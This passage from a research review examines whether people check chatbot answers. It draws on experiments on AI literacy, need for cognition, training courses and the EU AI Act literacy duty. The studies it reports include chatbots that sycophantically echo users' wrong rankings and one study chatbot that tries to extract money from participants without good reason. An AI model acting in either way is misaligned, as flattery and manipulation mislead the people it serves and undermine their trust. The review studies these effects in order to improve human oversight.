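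Most of these experiments also kept people from checking answers against outside sources. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who said they had used it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked elsewhere. Need for cognition could be more or less strongly linked to opening a source or searching the web than to solving a puzzle. People high in the trait also score higher on the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale, but that scale is a questionnaire and doesn't record what they check.

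Another problem is that Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition after the puzzles, and Jones and colleagues measured it after the conversations. Someone who has just let a chatbot do seven puzzles may be less inclined to say that she enjoys hard thinking. Part of the link between the trait and the behaviour could therefore exist because the behaviour affected how people answered the questionnaire.

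Finally, the AI was wrong far more often than current chatbots are on most everyday questions. It was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and nearly always in those by Marcoccia and colleagues, so people had many chances to notice errors. If the assistant had been wrong 2% of the time, a person who asked it about all seven puzzles would have had an 87% chance of never seeing a wrong answer. People who enjoy thinking might keep scrutinising its answers anyway, or they might stop after repeatedly finding nothing wrong. Finding out would take a much longer experiment with far fewer errors.

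## Do people who know more about AI check it more?

People who know more about AI don't clearly check its answers more often, but in some studies they do better when the AI is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify*, the website-logging experiment mentioned earlier. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions for ten pence each, on top of an hourly rate. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers, chosen at random for each person, were wrong. People could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

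The chatbot's wrong answers nearly fit the questions. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname. The chatbot answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. Another question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India, but the chatbot answered the malaria mosquito.

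Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions. They were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong.

The researchers measured AI literacy by asking people how well they knew seven terms: generative AI, token, hallucination, large language model, transformer, retrieval-augmented generation and prompt. People rated their own knowledge and didn't have to define the terms. The table compares this self-rated literacy with trust in chatbots. As in the earlier table of traits, each number is the factor by which the odds change for each standard deviation, and a question mark means the result could easily be due to chance.

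| What people did | Trust in chatbots | Self-rated AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a non-AI website | 0.07 | 1.79 (?) |
| Opened another AI source | 0.31 | 1.48 (?) |
| Asked the chatbot something | 2.69 | 1.42 (?) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.03 | 0.86 (?) |
| Answered correctly, chatbot wrong | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| Answered correctly, chatbot right | 1.72 | 0.86 (?) |

People with more trust in AI were much less likely to open other websites (log-odds coefficient −2.72), while literacy did not reliably predict whether people opened them (0.58, p = .20). Both coefficients overstate the differences across the whole group, because the analysis accounts for each person's own tendency to check, and those tendencies varied enormously. By a standard approximation, higher trust multiplies the odds of checking by about 0.44 on average across the group, and higher literacy multiplies them by about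 1.2. The 95% range for literacy runs from about 0.9 to 1.6, so the experiment doesn't rule out that literate people check somewhat more.

AI literacy did predict who answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong (0.41, p = .012), but opening more non-AI websites did not. One reason may be that the researchers took the wrong options from misleading answers common in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people treated one such page as enough confirmation. People also mostly ignored the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they opened.

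People who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest using them to check answers. But they were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. So the kind of person who asks a second AI may be more accurate even without the second answer.

The sample may not be typical either. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. Both could have raised the number of people who checked everything.

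### Catching errors without checking more

In the shopkeeper's inequality, d is the chance that a check finds the error. Two people can check equally often and have very different values of d. Suppose each checks 60% of the wrong answers she gets. If one finds the error in 30% of those checks and the other in 60%, the first catches 18% of the errors and the second catches 36%.

The forest question shows how this could happen. Both people open a page that puts French Guiana at the top of a ranking. The first takes this as confirmation. The second knows that chatbots often overlook a condition in a question, so she rereads the question, notices the word "country" and looks up whether French Guiana is one. If the first person had opened a second page with the same ranking, she would have checked more without learning anything new.

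AI literacy could also help people who don't open any web pages. Someone who knows about this weakness might reread the man-eater question and realise that mosquitoes are not a single animal. This is scrutiny rather than verification, and a log of visited websites would not record it.

The researchers also suggest that AI literacy affects how well people judge what they find more than how often they look. This is a guess, because they didn't record what people read, but the pattern of answers fits it fairly well. People with higher literacy were not reliably less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer, yet they were more likely to choose the right one. Both can be true because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong chatbot answers, a typical person accepts 60, finds the right answer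 to 25 and picks another wrong option for 15. With the odds in the table, a person one standard deviation higher in literacy would accept about 56, find the right answer to 34 and pick another wrong option for 10. Most of her advantage would come from choosing better among the remaining options after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

AI-literate people may also have had other advantages. They tended to be younger and to use chatbots more, and the analysis did not adjust for age, education or frequency of use. Someone who recognises "retrieval-augmented generation" may simply read more or be better at finding things out. The researchers also asked about literacy after the task, so doing well or badly could have influenced how people rated themselves.

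Another possibility is that AI-literate people check selectively. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026) reports a survey of 311 university students in which AI literacy had a modest positive link with scores on a questionnaire about safe AI use, which covers alertness to errors and recovery from them. In follow-up interviews, 12 highly AI-literate people said they didn't always verify answers and decided based on the stakes, how well they knew the subject, how much effort it would take and whether they would be held responsible. That would be a sensible use of limited time if they chose the right answers to check, but interviews can't show whether the answers they skipped were correct.

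Most people in the website experiment were not good at choosing which answers to check. After each question, they rated how hard it was for the chatbot. When they thought a question was too hard for it, they were more likely to look at other websites and much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with other questions, their odds of answering these correctly were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot was wrong but only 0.2 times as high when it was right, and overall they did slightly worse. This resembles the blanket suspicion described earlier, applied to particular questions. But since the ratings came after the answers, some people may have called a question hard because they had already found a page that disagreed with the chatbot.

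The chatbot's tone affected whether people accepted its answers, but not how much they checked them. Some participants, chosen at random, got the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice those of people who saw a neutral style (p = .030). The researchers emphasise this result, but the odds of accepting a right answer rose almost as much (1.9 times, p = .057), so warmth probably makes people more likely to accept answers in general. Only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them said it made them trust the chatbot less.

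The researchers made the chatbot warm mainly by telling it to be "a warm, friendly assistant" that uses emojis. A user who knows how easily a company can do this has a reason to ignore the tone. But the analysis didn't test whether warmth had less effect on people with higher AI literacy, so it's unknown whether this knowledge protects them.

### Studies in which literate people were more careful

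A programming experiment gives better evidence that AI-literate people treat bad advice differently from good advice. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) found that AI-literate people took less advice from an AI, especially "but not exclusively" when the advice was bad.

The study's protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, has programmers write Python code for three short tasks. After each task, they see code for it from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and can revise their own, then learn how well both versions did. On the second task, half of the programmers get Copilot code that refers to data columns that don't exist. Copilot makes this mistake because it can't see the data file and has to guess the column names. The programmers can see the file, so they can catch the error by comparing the names.

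The researchers measure how far a programmer's code moves towards Copilot's, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the pathology experiment. Programmers fill in an AI literacy scale published by Weber and colleagues in 2023. The planned analysis adjusts for programming skill, because a good programmer might notice a wrong column name without knowing anything about AI. The journal BISE lists the study among its *Registered Reports*, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the data were collected. The researchers therefore had less freedom to choose an analysis that made literacy look important.

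The effect was probably small. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's second-hand summary of the finished paper, reports that advice-taking among 542 programmers fell by 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in literacy. That figure is an average across good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether more literate programmers judged advice better or just trusted all of it less. The word "especially" suggests some better judgement, though "not exclusively" suggests some general distrust too.

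The other encouraging study found a clearer link, but relied on students' own reports of their checking. Liu, Zhang and Pan (2026), in *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving*, surveyed 1,206 mechanical engineering students at three Chinese universities in May and June 2026. The students rated their own AI literacy on 20 statements and then took a 12-question test. In one question, an AI had analysed a cantilever (a beam fixed at one end) as if it rested on supports at both ends, and students had to recognise the mistake.

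Students with higher test scores said they checked AI answers more often, for example by redoing a calculation or looking up the relevant technical standard. The standardised link was 0.32 after adjusting for gender, year of study, AI use, AI courses and university. On a five-point scale of how often they reported checking, students with 10 right answers would on average score about a third of a point higher than students with 5.

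The students also examined two flawed pieces of AI work. In one, the AI had recommended an aluminium alloy based only on its strength, although the bracket it was for would be welded and used by the sea. Students earned points for identifying the flaw, saying what evidence they would check, considering the risks and proposing a correction. Those with higher test scores did better, and so did those who reported more checking.

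All these measures overlap, which probably makes the links between them look stronger than they are. Some test questions are about when and how to verify AI output, and naming suitable checks could earn students up to a third of the points for each flawed piece of work. Engineering knowledge would help with all of the measures. Nobody supervised the students, so some could have used a chatbot on the literacy test. Liu and colleagues found that the data were also consistent with the reverse order, in which students who are better at engineering check more because they know how. The study supports a link between tested literacy and reported checking but can't show that one causes the other.

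### Studies in which literate people were more confident

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found that people who rated their AI literacy higher were worse at judging their own work with AI. In their first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test using ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per problem. They got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but thought they had got about 17.

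Afterwards, they filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. People who scored higher on technical knowledge and critical appraisal were more confident in their answers but judged their own performance less accurately. A second study, which paid its 452 participants for judging their performance accurately, had similar results.

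The studies also tested for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overrate themselves the most. It disappeared when people used ChatGPT, because nearly everyone overrated themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the solution.

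In the heuristic-systematic model, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough, so someone who is too confident will stop too soon. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern, though not in relation to literacy. People who relied more on AI advice were more confident afterwards in both the AI and themselves, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own competence relied on the advice less appropriately.

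Fernandes and colleagues measured how people judged their own scores, not whether they checked ChatGPT's answers. Both the literacy questionnaire and the estimated score depend on how highly people think of themselves. Someone who tends to rate herself highly will look literate and overconfident even if her knowledge of AI affects neither. Participants also filled in the questionnaire just after the task, so those who thought it had gone well may have rated their literacy higher. The result is a good reason to doubt self-ratings, but weak evidence that learning about AI makes people careless.

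*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were generally more open to using AI. The researchers attribute this to a feeling that AI is magical, which is stronger among people who know little about how it works. People who are less open to AI may avoid some of its errors by asking it less, as people high in need for cognition did in the puzzle experiments.

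The relation may also be nonlinear. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. People with a little background tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. If overreliance were 40% among beginners, 55% among people with some knowledge and 40% among experts, a test for a linear trend could show no effect. Most of the studies described here used such a test.

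### Does it matter how researchers measure literacy?

The engineering study offers the best comparison of self-rated and tested literacy because the same students did both. The correlation was only 0.265. At that level, a student in the top half for self-rated literacy would have about a 59% chance of being in the top half on the test, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some of the mismatch comes from imprecise measurement, since the test had just 12 questions, but correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.33.

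The table shows how each kind of literacy correlated with the outcomes.

| | Self-rated literacy | Tested literacy |
|---|---|---|
| How often students said they check AI answers | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Score on the two flawed pieces of AI work | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Students' self-rated AI literacy was related to how much checking they reported, but hardly at all to how well they dealt with faulty AI work. When the analysis controlled for test scores and reported checking, students who rated themselves higher did slightly worse. Judged by self-ratings alone, AI literacy would have seemed almost unrelated to finding AI errors. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a student workshop, likewise found that self-reports about generative AI did not predict how students used a chatbot or how well they did.

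There was also weak evidence that confidence makes checking less effective. Among students who rated themselves one standard deviation below average, each extra point of reported checking went with 2.2 more points out of 12 on the flawed AI work, compared with 1.7 among students one standard deviation above average. Confident students might check mainly to confirm what they already think. But the difference explained only about 0.2% of the variation in scores, and Liu and colleagues calculate that their sample was too small to detect it reliably.

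Self-rated literacy did predict better answers in *The Decision to Verify*, so the kind of measure can't explain everything. This is possibly because its questions were more specific. Someone who has never heard of "retrieval-augmented generation" is less likely to believe they understand it than to believe they evaluate AI critically, so self-ratings on specific terms may partly measure vocabulary.

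### Does familiarity make people trust AI more?

People often learn about AI by using it, and frequent use could also make them trust it more. In the website experiment, people who used chatbots more often rated their own AI literacy higher (a correlation of 0.41) and had higher trust (0.33). Their knowledge might therefore encourage checking while their trust discourages it.

The experiment's main analysis compared people with equal trust, so it can't show the combined effect of literacy and trust. By its estimates, an AI-literate person would check no more than other people if she also trusted chatbots about a fifth of a standard deviation more than average, and she would check less if her trust were slightly higher still. The estimate for literacy is imprecise, so the true threshold could be quite different.

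A Danish survey suggests that familiarity with AI and trust in it don't always go together. In *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 514 adults in 2024 and tested their knowledge with true-or-false statements. About 76% knew that generative AI's output is not always true, but only 40% knew that it produces text by predicting the next word. When the researchers analysed 29 answers and background facts together, experience with ChatGPT and similar tools had no direct link to either trust or knowledge. However, their method leaves out weak links, and 514 people is a small sample for so many variables.

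Trust was related to particular beliefs. People who thought generative AI was reliable were more likely to believe, wrongly, that it uses only trustworthy sources. People who found it welcoming were more likely to know that it takes the earlier conversation into account. A total literacy score combines facts that go with a more favourable view of AI and facts that go with a less favourable one, so it could show no link with trust even if both kinds mattered.

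Familiarity with AI is also sometimes associated with less reliance on it. The protocol for the programming experiment cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely as those familiar with it to match their treatment decisions to its recommendations. However, unlike an ordinary user with a medical question, clinicians have medical training to fall back on, and those who knew about AI may have had more practice at disagreeing with it.

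### Use, confidence and checking are different outcomes

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we look at what each study measured.

| Study | Literacy measure | Outcome | What went with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Self-rated knowledge of seven terms | Websites opened | No reliable difference |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Self-rated knowledge of seven terms | Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | More right answers |
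| Leffrang and colleagues | Scale by Weber and colleagues | Use of the AI's code | Less use, especially of bad code |
| Liu and colleagues | Test of 12 scenarios | Reported checking | More checking |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating on 31 items | Accuracy in judging one's own score | Less accuracy |

All of these results could be true of the same person. A programmer who knows a lot about AI might take less of its advice, notice more of its mistakes and still overrate her finished code. She might also open no more websites than her colleagues, because she can spot a wrong column name by reading the code.

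Only the website experiment and the engineering students' reports of their own checking address how often people check. They differ in three ways, each of which could explain why their results disagree. The students took a test, while people in the website experiment rated themselves. The students also described their usual habits, while the website experiment logged behaviour on six questions. Finally, the students' test included questions about checking, so students who value checking would tend to do well on it.

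Even asking people directly about checking can be misleading. In the website experiment, 82 people opened a non-AI site for every question, but when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, only 33 said they always checked. Many of the others said it depended on the answer. They may have been describing what they normally do, or they may not have counted a quick glance at Google's results as a check.

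## Does teaching people how AI works improve their checking?

Teaching people about AI often changes what they believe about it and sometimes how they use it. But no trial described here reports whether such teaching makes people check AI answers against outside evidence more often.

Studies that measure what people already know about AI can't show whether teaching them improves their checking, because people who choose to learn about AI may already be more motivated. Suppose motivated employees catch 50% of AI errors, other employees catch 20%, and an optional AI course has no effect. If 80% of the people who sign up are motivated, compared with 30% of those who don't, the people who took the course will catch 44% of errors and their colleagues 29%. Randomly assigning people to the course avoids this problem because the two groups should be about equally motivated, although small groups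 can still differ by chance.

### A short text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The 17 students in the control group read a short introduction to ChatGPT, mostly about its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction and a much longer section on how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts, where it fails and how to use it wisely. This section included screenshots of mistakes, including one where ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

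Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles designed for students four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and its working, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could either use ChatGPT's answer or pick one of four others.

| | Short text | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
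| Made the correct decision about ChatGPT's answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The difference in overreliance between the groups could easily be due to chance, while the difference in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025). The trial had too few students to rule out an effect of the text on overreliance. The averages and their spread are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

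If 95% of ChatGPT's answers had been right and students had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, the control group would have made the correct decision 79% of the time and the taught group 63%.

Puppart and Aru left out five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, but they mention no similar rule for the short text. The excluded students were probably among the least motivated, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable, but this should have made the full text look better.

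### Why the text didn't help

The text may have made students doubt ChatGPT in general without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Puppart and Aru are sceptical of this explanation because general doubt should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance did fall slightly, and the trial was too small to rule out a fall as large as the 18-point rise in underreliance, so this explanation remains plausible.

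Similarly, students who spent more time deciding accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The full text didn't make students take longer to decide, so there is no sign that it made them think harder.

The text's advice also didn't suit the puzzles. It told students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning and look up facts elsewhere. But they had only a screenshot, which already showed the reasoning, and the puzzles contained no facts to look up. They needed to read the working line by line, which the text gave them no practice in. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted the answer.

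The trial also gave students little reason to make the effort. They could win one of five €20 gift cards, but getting more puzzles right didn't improve their chances. The experiments with pay and feedback suggest that a reward for right answers might have made them more careful.

Finally, some students may have doubted ChatGPT but been unable to find the right answer themselves, since knowing how a language model works doesn't help much with a puzzle about clocks or weights. When students rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), and blind guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

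The text also warned that ChatGPT may get even simple maths and logic problems wrong, which was true of the 2024 model in the trial but is now out of date.

### Other texts and warnings

Puppart and Aru report that two earlier trials had better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Such a warning helps people identify which cases to doubt, whereas Puppart and Aru's participants read that ChatGPT's mistakes can appear unpredictably. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute AI literacy text for university students reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may differ because earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

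An alternative to teaching people how AI works is to change the answers it gives them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Of four randomly assigned groups, one saw the ordinary advice, one saw it with a reminder to verify it, one saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and one saw guidance that didn't state the answer directly.

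The changes reduced overreliance but generally also made people reject useful advice. Only the reminder helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, and only on the logic questions. Guidance without a direct answer made people better at relying on their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. It worked better in the car-shopping experiment described earlier, perhaps because people there could ask the AI again, whereas Bo and colleagues' participants saw advice written in advance.

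### Longer courses and practice

A two-hour workshop in a French school had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* compared 76 students aged about 13 to 15 who attended the workshop with 40 who didn't. The workshop explained how language models write text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, students then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt.

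Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports that the taught students used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the other group used 66.7%. When they used one, the taught students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also differed more between complete and incomplete prompts, which suggests they were better at recognising poor answers. Their final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with the other group's 10.3.

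The workshop therefore seems to have taught students to keep working on a poor answer. But asking follow-up questions isn't verification, and the study didn't measure whether students looked anything up. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because school timetables determined which classes attended. That is better than letting keen students volunteer, but the classes may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling, so the taught group may have lost some of its less diligent students.

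In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) randomly assigned 60 adults to one of two kinds of training. Everyone watched a short video about AI, including its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned to write clearer prompts. The other learned to guard against sycophancy by leaving their own assumptions out of prompts and asking for criticism and evidence.

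Before and after the training, participants ranked options in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final answer. People who started with a poor ranking tended to get poor advice, because the chatbot repeated many of their mistakes. After the sycophancy training, it was less likely to put a wrong option in exactly the same position as the user had. The odds were about a quarter of those expected from the change in the other group. But it repeated as many of the users' wrong choices overall, and the two groups' final rankings were about equally accurate.

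Some of the improvement may not be due to the training. Before the training, the chatbot copied the sycophancy group's mistakes more closely than the other group's by one measure, so it might have copied them less the next time anyway. The trial also compared two courses and had no untrained group, so it can't show what effect the general AI video had.

AI errors can still mislead people even after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

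Doctors who received recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free recommendations. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with errors, since the recommendations for the other three were sound. All the doctors had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

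### Learning when to be careful

People may benefit more from learning which questions are risky. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (2025). The participants were 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, some saw similar information in images, and a control group saw neither. Members of the public helped design the materials.

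Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Some questions were lower-risk, such as what a blood test measures, and others were higher-risk, such as what a person's own result means.

| | Control | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ChatGPT, out of 5 | 3.14 | 3.70 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, out of 5 | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |
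| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |

The materials made people more cautious about the higher-risk questions but no less willing to ask the others, even though their overall trust in ChatGPT fell. This is the clearest sign in these trials that teaching can make people selective. However, Ayre and colleagues asked only what people intended to do, and avoiding a question is different from checking the answer. The test also closely matched the lesson, so participants may just have remembered which questions to avoid.

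One trial taught people in detail how AI is trained and measured how they acted in response to persuasion, rather than to factual errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans to either watch a video about the history of AI or complete a tutorial called LLMimic. In the tutorial, people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers, choose the answers that a reward system prefers, and see whether each choice improves their score.

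Participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without a good reason, or promoted a particular hotel. Those who had completed the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, and their odds of doing what the chatbot wanted were 0.58 times those of participants who hadn't. For example, if the chatbot persuaded 50% of people without the tutorial, it would persuade about 37% of those with it. The difference in odds was only just statistically significant (p = .045).

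Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a loss of trust can't easily explain why the tutorial made people harder to persuade. But the tutorial also taught people how language models use emotional appeals and personal details, so the explanation of how AI works may not be what helped. Resisting a request for money also differs from finding a false statement. People who took the tutorial were less likely to go along with either chatbot, the charity's or the dishonest one, which could reflect general caution.

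### What was taught and what changed

| Study | What people learned | Beliefs | Behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, where it fails, tips for using it | Felt better informed about how it works and how to use it, but not clearly about its limits | Rejected more right answers | No clear gain |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | How AI works and fails, with practice judging answers | Little change | Asked more follow-up questions | Slightly higher scores |
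| Koyuturk and colleagues | How to avoid sycophantic answers | Not reported | Got advice that copied their rankings less closely | No clear gain |
| Ayre and colleagues | Which health questions are risky | More knowledge, less trust | Intended to ask fewer risky questions | Not measured |
| Fan and colleagues | How AI training and persuasion work | Higher self-rated literacy, no extra loss of trust | Did what the chatbot wanted less often | Not measured |

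Most of these studies combined several kinds of teaching, so we can't tell which part mattered. Still, people became more selective when they practised judging answers or learned which questions were risky. Puppart and Aru's text explained how ChatGPT works and gave a long list of its failures, but it didn't include practice or a usable way to find errors in the puzzles.

In the shopkeeper's inequality, a general warning raises p, the perceived chance of an error, for every answer, while learning where errors are likely raises p only for some answers. Practice can raise d, the chance that a check finds the error. But an unmotivated person may learn all this and still not check.

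It is also unclear how long the effects last. The French students took their test two days after the workshop, while participants in the trials by Puppart and Aru, Koyuturk and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues went straight from the lesson to the task. People could forget the lesson within a few months.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work to ensure that their staff were AI literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The reasons given include the burden on smaller companies. The European Commission had proposed removing the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer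 version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law doesn't require standardised training or certificates, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The trials suggest that training can improve people's knowledge of AI, but give little reason to expect that a short general course will make staff catch more AI errors. The duty also has wider aims, such as awareness of AI's opportunities and risks, which most of these trials didn't test. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends evaluating training regularly, and an employer that wants staff to check AI answers better could test them on a mixture of right and wrong answers from their own work.

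## Have motivation and AI literacy been tested together?

Three recent surveys measured some form of both motivation and AI literacy, but none tested whether AI literacy affects checking more among motivated people. Two did find an interaction, one for information overload and the other for trouble controlling one's AI use. Lau and colleagues measured something closer to checking, using a questionnaire and a fact-checking task, but they didn't measure AI literacy.

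### The Critical Thinking in AI Use scale

Lau and colleagues began with 90 statements adapted from three older questionnaires on critical thinking. In the first of their six studies, 24 university students and recent graduates sorted a shortlist by what each statement seemed to measure, which left 27. The other five studies involved 1,341 people. Answers from 270 US adults cut the list to 13 statements. Data from two more US samples, of 376 and 290 people, confirmed that the statements fell into three groups and showed how the scale related to other traits. Another 92 people answered the questionnaire twice, one week apart, 122 answered it twice, two weeks apart, and 191 did the fact-checking task.

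| Part of the scale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" |
| Motivation to understand AI | 4 | "I try to understand how AI creates its answers whenever I can" |
| Reflection | 4 | "I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment" |

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The total score is the average of the three parts:

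total = (verification + motivation + reflection)/3

People who scored higher for verification also tended to score higher for motivation, with a moderate correlation of 0.48 after allowing for measurement error. About 23% of the variation in one part goes with variation in the other. The whole scale had a correlation of 0.36 with need for cognition and 0.70 with a general questionnaire on critical thinking. The second correlation is less impressive because Lau and colleagues adapted their statements from three questionnaires, including that one.

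Scores on the scale were unrelated to a standard measure of the tendency to give answers that make one look good (a correlation of 0.01). This suggests that people weren't claiming to check just to look good, though they could still misremember how often they check. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 over one week and 0.65 over two weeks.

High scorers on the scale did no better than low scorers on four trick questions, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. Lau and colleagues, who had expected high scorers to do better, suggest that such questions mostly measure intelligence and skill with numbers, and that many participants had seen them before. The scale may therefore predict little about how people do on puzzles like Shaw and Nave's.

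### The fact-checking task

The 191 people in the last study filled in the questionnaire and then judged 12 statements from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Six were true and six were false, and people marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Half of the statements had a link to a relevant page. The others had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. Lau and colleagues assigned the links at random, so no statement was always easier to check.

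For each extra point on the five-point scale, people got 6.91 percentage points more of the statements right, a little less than one statement out of 12. Scores on the scale accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy (R² = .06). Higher scorers also reported slightly more checking during the task, by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no statements) to 4 (all of them), but their scores accounted for only 2% of the variation in reported checking. People filled in the questionnaire before the task, so their performance can't have affected their answers, as it could have in several of the experiments described earlier.

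The higher accuracy may not have come from checking, though. Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so people could raise their scores by guessing instead. Guessing on two statements would on average add one right answer, or 8.3 points, which is more than the 6.91-point difference in accuracy.

The details fit this explanation as well as they fit checking. When a statement came with a useful page, an extra point on the scale went with 3.5 points more accuracy, which could easily be chance. Without a useful page, the difference was 10.3 points. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot gave them none, even though participants had been told they didn't need search engines or other AI tools. High scorers may have done so, but they could also have been less inclined to answer "unsure", or have known more about the topics to begin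 with, which Lau and colleagues did not measure. The verification part of the scale did predict accuracy on the statements with a useful page (4.7 points, p = .01), which is better evidence that people who say they check use a source they are given.

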